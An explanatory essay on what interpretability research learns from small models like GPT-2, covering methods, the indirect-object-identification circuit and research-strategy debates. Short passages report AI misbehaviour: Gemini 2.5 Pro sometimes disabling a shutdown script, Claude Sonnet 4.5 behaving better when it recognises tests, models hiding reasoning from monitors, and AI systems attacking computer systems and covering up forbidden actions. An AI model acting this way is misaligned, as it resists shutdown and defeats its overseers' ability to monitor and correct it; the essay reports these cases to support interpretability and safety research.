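# What interpretability research can and cannot learn from small language models such as GPT-2

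## Small language models and the methods used to look inside them

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, studies the network's internal computations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code. Language models are neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, but much of the best-known interpretability work used far smaller ones, above all GPT-2, a family that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers still commonly study its smallest member, GPT-2 small, seven years later.

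### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, or weights, which are numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, helps show what they do. An obvious next word is "sat".

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and this prompt comes to nine of them: eight words and a full stop. A space belongs to the token that follows it, so the "The" that opens the prompt and the " The" after the full stop are different tokens with separate entries in the vocabulary. (This detail matters when building test prompts, because a stray space changes the input.)

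The model then looks up each token in a table, which holds nearly a third of the model's parameters, to get a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The result is nine vectors, one per position. Researchers call the vector at a position, as it changes on its way through the model, the residual stream.

The changes happen in 12 layers, one after another, and each layer has two parts. The first holds 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. A head moves information between positions. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The second part is an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small an MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from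 the residual stream, and that number sets how much of a fixed direction the MLP adds back. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the residual stream, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design suits interpretability because researchers can examine each component's contribution on its own. Every component only adds, so the final vector is the starting vector plus 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Attention heads mostly route information between tokens, while MLPs mostly transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

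After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with every entry in its token table. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Interpretability papers often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right token, here " sat", minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, say " ran". Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of 3 means that the right token is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the wrong one, whatever the other 50,255 logits are.

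### Induction heads

Part of the reason " sat" gets a high score is a mechanism that recurs throughout this literature. Olsson and colleagues describe it as two attention heads working in sequence. The first copies information from each token to the next, so the position of " sat" now contains a record that the previous token was " cat". The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer. At the final " cat", it gives high weight to positions whose record matches the current token, in this case the position of " sat", and raises the logit of " sat". More generally, if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

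The formal definition of an induction head uses a test on a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, phrases from the training data cannot help the model predict the second pass, so it must rely on the first. The mechanism needs two steps, and Olsson and colleagues had earlier found it in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

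### The models that recur

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but held back the full model over concerns about deceptive and abusive text. It released the four sizes over the following nine months. The last came out on 5 November 2019, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*. The layer counts and widths below come from the original GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues. The parameter counts in that paper were wrong, as OpenAI later acknowledged, so older work calls the small model "117M".

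| Model | Parameters | Count in the original paper | Layers | Width of residual stream | Released in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 768 | February |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | May |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | August |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | November |

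Four other model families appear repeatedly. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built to study the effects of training and size. Meta released the first Llama models in 2023, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters according to *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024). Llama 3.1 followed in 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) has models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion, and its smallest models overlap in size with GPT-2.

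All of these models are much smaller and less capable than the frontier models of late 2026. An exact size ratio is hard to give because the leading companies generally don't publish parameter counts, but Olsson and colleagues were already writing in 2022 of frontier models with hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small and about 80 times the size of the largest Pythia. The gap in ability is probably more important for choosing a model. Barez and colleagues report that evaluators now test language models on professional knowledge, long documents, mathematical reasoning and coding, and GPT-2 small is too weak to be worth testing on any of these.

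### Base models and instruction-tuned models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token of text from the web. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it responds to a prompt by continuing it. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the information page for the small model on the site where most people download it, lists "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts" as one continuation of "Hello, I'm a language model,". The continuation is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't reply to the greeting.

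An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further on requests paired with good responses, and often also rewarded for responses that human or automated raters prefer. If asked for a short poem about rain, it will write one. A base model given the same prompt may well produce a second writing exercise, because such prompts often appear in lists of exercises on the web. Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 come in both forms, so researchers can compare the two. OpenAI released GPT-2 only as a base model, and Pythia's standard models are also base models.

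### The methods

The simplest method is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from a model's internal values. In the lecture slides *GPT-2 small*, Riemenschneider (2024) takes 1,000 English sentences with grammatical labels (25,533 words) and fits a logistic regression at each layer of GPT-2 small to identify which words are sentence subjects. He then repeats the exercise with a random baseline, which is needed because a classifier can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Even a probe that clearly beats its baseline shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

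To find out whether the model uses a component, researchers ablate it, which means removing or neutralising it and measuring how much worse the model performs. In the cat prompt, one could switch off an induction head and see how far the logit difference between " sat" and " ran" falls. The crude method is to set the head's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output, so they substituted that average instead. They were looking for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task, and found one with 26 attention heads that picks out the right name in a sentence with two people. They also found that when they removed certain heads, others took over the work, a problem that affects every ablation study because it makes a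 head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the replacement is usually only partial, about 70 percent in one study.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's values with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Because both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, the patch preserves the information they share, whereas an ablation can destroy it along with the information about the landmark.

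The direction of copying affects what the experiment shows. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour and a corrupted version of it doesn't. Copying values from the working run into the corrupted one shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. These tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so the second test misses both. The first test misses both heads when the behaviour needs them together, because restoring only one has no effect.

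Researchers use steering vectors to try to shift a model's output in a chosen way. They commonly compute the vector by averaging the residual stream over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it, then add it to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding a "praise minus complaint" vector while GPT-2 continues a film review should make the review kinder. Barez and colleagues cite work that found a vector of this kind for refusal, which makes a model more or less likely to decline a request. They add that a vector that works may not capture the property completely or be the only way the model represents it.

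Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the internal values of the first. Its encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a list eight times as long as the vector would have 6,144 entries. In the standard version, training minimises

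‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A good feature might respond to mentions of banks that hold money but not to mentions of river banks. Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour, so even a feature with a convincing label needs further testing.

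### How GPT-2 became the usual subject

All of these methods require access to a model's internal values, and researchers have full access to GPT-2's because anyone can download its weights. Hugging Face distributes them under the permissive MIT licence and has counted more than 10 million downloads of the small model in a single month. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte, so it runs on a laptop without a graphics card, and ablating all 144 attention heads one at a time takes little computation.

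Software tools also favoured GPT-2. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote the library TransformerLens because he was frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. It lets a user save, edit or replace any internal value as a model runs. Its documentation describes it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models", and the first example still loads GPT-2 small on an ordinary processor. For years, adding a new kind of model meant rewriting that model inside the library, so support lagged behind the field. GPT-2 has since lost most of this advantage. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the April 2026 version wraps existing models instead of rewriting them and covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

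Each result on GPT-2 makes the next study easier, because researchers can check a new finding or method against earlier work. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, was first tried on GPT-2. It converts the residual stream into token scores at every layer to show how a prediction develops. The name-picking circuit followed two years later. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) looked in the same small model for the components that make verbs agree with their subjects, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

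*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of language learning, likens GPT-2 small to the white mice of biology and argues that results from it transfer easily to most large language models because they share its basic design. The shared design makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it. The comparison also depends on the model having the behaviour being studied. Mice are useful for testing vaccines because they have immune systems, but GPT-2 small was never trained to follow instructions and is weak at recalling facts. A model can be easy to study and still lack the behaviour researchers want to explain, which limits what a study of it can show.

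## Deciding what the study is meant to show

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that makes its text more cheerful. This could be a training exercise, a test of steering vectors, a fact about GPT-2 small, evidence about language models in general, or a step toward controlling a deployed assistant. The experiment is the same each time, but each purpose requires something different of the model. GPT-2 small is sometimes the subject of the study, but more often it is a testbed, a convenient model from which researchers hope to learn about methods or other models.

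### Five purposes

Someone learning the methods, or writing software for them, needs a model that runs quickly, has open weights and comes with published results to check against. GPT-2 small has all of these. The cheerful-text experiment is an exercise that Neel Nanda recommended to newcomers in September 2025. The learner asks a large language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, computes a steering vector from GPT-2 small's average internal values on each set, and has a large model rate whether the steered text is happier. The averages should leave out each prompt's first token, because its abnormal internal values can spoil the result. The effect also varies a lot with the strength of the added vector, so the learner should try several.

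Testing a method requires a model for which some of the right answers are already available, and GPT-2 small partly meets this requirement. Researchers can run an automatic circuit-finding program on the name-picking task and compare its output with the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found. But that list is itself a research finding and may contain mistakes, so some tests use models with a known mechanism instead. The model should also resemble the ones on which people will eventually use the method, and GPT-2 small meets this requirement less well.

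A study that aims to explain one particular network, such as GPT-2 small, can examine any behaviour that network performs reliably. If certain heads pick out the right name in GPT-2 small, that remains true even if Llama or Qwen works differently. But few people need to know about GPT-2 small for its own sake. The name-picking circuit attracted attention largely because it was a worked example of what an explanation of a language model could look like.

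A general claim about language models needs evidence from a sample of them. A study of GPT-2 small alone can refute a claim about all language models but can't establish one. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* uses GPT-2 small to challenge the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that language models cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones. The study trained separate GPT-2 small models on ordinary English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with a "not" at the start or end of each sentence depending on whether its word count was even or odd. With 10,000 simple sentences, the final loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.83 for ordinary English, 1.63 for the odd-even rule and 1.81 for reversed sentences. The result is provisional because the study trained only one model per condition. If it holds up, it counts against the idea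 that language models learn all languages equally well, but it doesn't show that they all prefer natural ones.

Explaining a behaviour that matters for safety requires a model that has the behaviour. GPT-2 small can produce abusive text, so it could be used to study that, but it lacks most of what safety researchers now worry about, such as evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how this undermined Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at spotting the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The vector might have caused the bad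 behaviour directly instead of uncovering it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this, but say that such studies must check for it. No experiment on GPT-2 small could have found this effect of evaluation awareness, because the model has no assistant behaviour to change when it detects a test.

### Nanda's 2022 case for toy models

In 2022 Nanda argued for studying models even smaller than GPT-2 small. These toy language models learn from text in the same way as larger ones, and the 12 that Nanda released have between one and four layers. Their main attraction is that they leave less room for complexity between input and output. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output goes only into the token scores, so a researcher can see directly which tokens the neuron promotes. In GPT-2 small, a neuron in the first layer can also affect the 11 layers above it.

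Nanda argued that toy models could help in two ways, even though people care about real models, ideally very large ones. First, researchers might find circuits in toy models that recur in larger ones, as happened with induction heads. He reported that he and his colleagues had found these heads in every model they had examined, and that knowing about them helped to untangle the name-picking circuit. Second, toy models might teach researchers how to reverse-engineer a network. He was less confident about this, because some techniques that worked well in toy models had worked less well elsewhere.

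Nanda guessed that lessons from small models carried over to larger ones well enough to justify a good deal of work, provided that researchers also tested whether they did. He called whether they carry over an important and open scientific question. A researcher can therefore accept his case while expecting many individual findings to fail in larger models.

### The laboratory mouse argument

The comparison between GPT-2 small and laboratory mice, in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, makes a stronger claim. It rests on three premises:

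- GPT-2 is open, so researchers can control its training precisely, while most mainstream models are closed.
- Its design is typical, so experiments on it carry over easily to most large language models.
- It is weak, so its preference for natural language is easy to see. A far more powerful model might master the impossible languages by sheer memory.

Openness is no longer much of a reason to prefer GPT-2, because Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen also have open weights. The more important premise, that experiments carry over between models with a shared design, is ambiguous. It can mean that the same procedure will run on another transformer, the type of network to which GPT-2 and nearly all current language models belong. That is usually true, but the mouse comparison holds only if the procedure also gives the same result, and a shared design can't guarantee that. The study's own GPT-2 models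 all have the same design, yet they make different predictions because they learned from different text. Training determines how a network uses the operations its design makes available.

The network's design matters to some extent. The study also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, and found much smaller differences between the languages. If more training runs confirm this, the preference probably depends on something that transformers have and LSTMs lack. That would be a reason to expect the preference in other transformers, but it wouldn't prove they have it.

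The premise about weakness undermines the one about transfer, because if powerful models learn impossible languages about as easily as natural ones, the finding from GPT-2 small does not hold for them. More training data had a similar effect in the study itself. With about 100 million words, the odd-even rule no longer made learning harder, with a final loss of 2.73 compared to 2.81 for ordinary English. Reversed sentences were still harder to learn, with a final loss of 3.54.

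A defender could say that powerful models have the same underlying preference but that it is less visible in their results. That may be right, but it needs a test that could detect the preference in a powerful model, perhaps by using less data or harder rules. Without one, no result could count against the claim, because a difference between the languages would confirm the preference and the absence of one would be taken to mean that the preference was there but not visible.

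Biologists still test a vaccine in humans after it protects mice, and many candidates fail at that stage. Similarly, a result from GPT-2 small is a good reason to run the experiment on a larger model.

### Google DeepMind's turn to current models

By September 2025 Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was recommending Qwen3 as a default model family for research. Its models come in many sizes and can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Most are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token, which makes them easier to study than models that use only some. He still used GPT-2 small for exercises such as the happiness vector, which are meant for learning rather than for discovering something new.

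The team explained its broader change of direction that December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and now wanted to work on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. In its procedure, researchers start with a goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then pick a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that would indicate progress toward the goal, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if those fail.

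Several premises support this. One is that current models are much more interesting. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that researchers could not have studied evaluation awareness empirically even a year earlier. Another is that progress on full reverse-engineering has been disappointing, partly because other components can take over when one is ablated. A third is that older methods fit current models poorly. Activation patching typically examines a single prediction, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, choosing each one partly at random.

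Nanda, Engels and colleagues explicitly exclude tiny language models such as GPT-2 small from their list of good places to begin open-ended exploration, along with toy models and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They think these models are so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. They accept that great projects on such models are possible, but want them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task.

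Part of the team's argument applies to models of any size. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, initially trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell how useful a lower error was. It learned much more from trying to do things with the features. For example, it had predicted that probes built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. The features helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what to look for. A study of GPT-2 small can avoid improving a measure without knowing its value by making a prediction about the model's behaviour that could turn out to be wrong.

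It is harder to compare interpretability methods with simpler ones on GPT-2 small. When researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was unsure whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's internals. GPT-2 small doesn't write out its reasoning or follow instructions, so a study of it can't show that examining a model's internals works better than reading its reasoning or giving it instructions.

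How much all this matters depends on the researcher's aims. The team says that its approach follows from wanting AGI to go well, or from wanting results within about ten years. Someone who wants to understand networks for their own sake could reject both aims, although the team would still want that person to test their ideas objectively. Findings from current models also need to transfer. The goal in the Sonnet 4.5 case was to suppress evaluation awareness in future models, so Sonnet was also a testbed, though one much closer to those models than GPT-2 small is.

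### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to understand networks fully because behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming against its developers, and a full account of the mechanism could settle the question. Gao also thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. Google DeepMind's team also expects future systems to differ, but concludes that researchers should study the closest models available, while Gao thinks they should look for principles, even if that means starting with models less like those future systems.

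This programme needs small models because its methods can't yet handle large ones. Gao trains weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. Gao compares the resulting circuits with the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and it leaves the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex.

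The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. Researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the whole training distribution, whereas earlier work had averaged over prompts for the task. An average over task prompts contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that two names appear, and this can mask what a circuit is missing.

The comparison has an important weakness, which Gao acknowledges. The researchers trained these new models to be easy to interpret, so a simple circuit in one of them doesn't mean that GPT-2 small contains an equally simple one. Gao guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models. The hope is to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, and use the lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-2 is therefore a distant goal for Gao, although most researchers treat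 it as an easy place to start.

According to one reply to the post, no human could completely understand an AI system, even in principle, because the system absorbs so much of the world's detail. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. This objection is weaker for a small model, which has less detail to check, so anyone pursuing complete understanding has a reason to start with one. Gao concedes that full understanding may not be possible and that existing techniques all score zero on the field's strictest measures.

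### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long shared the aim of fully understanding models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also continuing basic science, and was starting to describe what models do at other levels of abstraction.

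One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning, which worked well in the Gemini case, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That makes tools for inspecting a model's internal values more urgent. Another reason is that AI systems have actually misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

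GPT-2 small is no use for investigating such incidents, and most researchers can't look inside Claude. Their realistic alternative is a larger open model, and some of the newest methods already have public demonstrations on one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved way to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 220 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

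## Checking that the model can do the task

Before looking inside a model, a researcher needs to confirm that it shows the behaviour they want to explain, because interpretability methods don't check this. If someone ablates each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn on a task the model can't do, some heads will still have larger effects than others, and the ranking could easily be mistaken for a finding. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful.

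The check has five steps:

1. Write a few hundred prompts that vary everything the task shouldn't depend on, such as names, places and word order.
2. Choose a measure of success.
3. Work out what a model without the ability would score.
4. Run the model and compare.
5. Decide whether the gap is large enough to need explaining.

The third step is easy to get wrong. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Picking one of the two names at random would score 50%, but if every prompt had this order, a model that always repeated the first name in the sentence would score 100%. Half the prompts should therefore introduce John first.

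A study that uses activation patching should also check that the model answers the corrupted prompts correctly, if those have right answers of their own. Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 0.5B correctly answered all 50 of their multiple-choice test questions when the options were labelled A to D, but only 52% when the labels were random letters. Patching between those two sets would partly compare prompts where the model can do the task with prompts where it can't.

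### Choosing a measure

Suppose the model gives " the" a logit of 16, " Mary" 15 and " John" 12, and all other tokens are negligible. The model's top answer is " the", which is not a name, but it ranks " Mary" well above " John".

| Measure | Result here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer accuracy | Wrong | An unrelated word can decide it |
| Accuracy between the two names | Right | Ignores the size of the lead |
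| Rank of " Mary" | 2nd | Changes only when two tokens swap places |
| Probability of " Mary" | 27% | Depends on every other token |
| Logit difference | 3 | Can be positive when the top answer is something else |

For example, on this task, Mueller and colleagues found that the right name was GPT-2 small's top answer 92% of the time, compared to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 65 times as large. When they compared only the two names, both models scored 100%. Llama ranked the right name above the wrong one, but its top answer was some other word more often than GPT-2's was.

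Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. It cancels out anything that raises both names equally, such as a mechanism that only predicts that a name comes next. It also suits a network whose components add to the residual stream. Probabilities suit such a network less well, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an extreme example, where raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22.

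The choice of metric also affects what researchers find later. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. The logit difference has its own flaw, since it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the patch has only damaged the model. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

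The initial check should ideally report both the logit difference and how often the right answer is the model's top prediction. If only the logit difference is high, the study is about how the model ranks two names, a narrower behaviour than completing the sentence correctly.

### Indirect object identification

The Mary and John prompt is an example of indirect object identification, the name-picking task from earlier sections. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates and 100 English first names. They included both name orders and used only names, places and objects that are single tokens. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, with most of the rest on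 other words.

Scores vary with the prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used 16 names and measured a logit difference of 3.73, and the correct name scored higher on every prompt. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports an accuracy of about 91% on its own version of the task. A baseline from one study therefore can't replace a check on another study's prompts.

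The task suits a weak model because the answer is in the prompt. GPT-2 small needs no facts about Mary or John and only has to copy the right one of two names. It doesn't have to follow an instruction either, because the sentence stops where the name belongs. It does far worse when the answer isn't in the prompt. Mueller and colleagues found that it got 0% of additions and 10% of subtractions right with numbers of up to two digits.

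The task is also easier to study because it has an obvious candidate algorithm, which is to find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

### The circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, using a variant of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the prompt containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach a chosen destination without passing through other heads. If the logit difference fell, the head was sending useful information to that destination. They started with the logits as the destination, then repeated the process with the heads they had just found as the new destinations.

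They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order in which information flows.

| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and also signal the repetition |
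| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, 59% of their attention went to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated each head's output if it attended to only one name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

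The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with altered names or positions. The results roughly fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. The name signal t works the same way, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Later work with sparse autoencoders suggested that the position signal actually records whether a name comes before or after "and".

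Two of the classes were surprises. Induction heads usually predict the next token, but this circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the backups to develop, but they didn't test this.

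### Whether the circuit is faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs running. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally, and F(M) is the full model's average logit difference.

A circuit C is faithful to a model M if its performance, F(C), is close to the model's, F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

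It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. If it lacks a backup, removing some of its heads will hurt the circuit more than the same removal hurts the model. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the following gap should therefore be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes and found only small gaps. But when they searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit failed this test, and because the sets that exposed the problem mixed heads from several classes, it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

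The circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. To test this, researchers look, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal makes its contribution visible. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 9 in layer 7 cut the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed, but some backup heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

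Faithfulness is a weak test on its own. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, but the completeness tests easily showed that it was missing parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found a similar problem with automatic circuit-finding methods. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one could behave worse on new prompts.

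The 87% also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports scores from below 0% to above 100% when details of the measurement vary, such as whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Scores also differed widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

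Newer studies often define faithfulness as a ratio, as Mueller and colleagues do:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure and ∅ is the model with every component ablated, so 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same ratio for completeness, but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, so the ideal is 0. Mueller and colleagues caution that a low score is weak evidence of completeness, because removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance.

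Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. This supports the role of repetition, but also shows that the three-step algorithm is too simple. With both names repeated, the algorithm would discard both and have nothing to output, yet the model still ranked the right name higher on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

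### A borderline score

Most tasks don't give results as clear as 99.3%. Suppose a model gets 62% of 200 two-choice prompts right. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 69%. Guessing would produce a score this far from 50% less than once in 1,000 tries, so the model is doing something right.

But 62% is a weak result, because a model that could solve only 24% of the prompts and guessed on the rest would score the same. A circuit found here would explain a slight tendency toward the right answer, and presenting it as how the model does the task would be misleading. Faithfulness percentages also become unstable when the full model's logit difference is small, because it is the denominator. If it averages only 0.3, a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit, like the one Wang and colleagues found,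 would be larger than the whole effect.

The standard error may also be too small. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but 200 prompts built from five templates share most of their wording, and one odd template can move the score by many points. Researchers should check the score for each template, name order and object before trusting the average. If the result is still borderline, they can look for a type of prompt that the model handles reliably, confirm this on new prompts of that type, and limit their claim to it. Otherwise, it is usually better to change the task or the model.

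### Why a model fails

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability. The prompt's format may lower the score, or the tokenizer may split the names or answers into several tokens.

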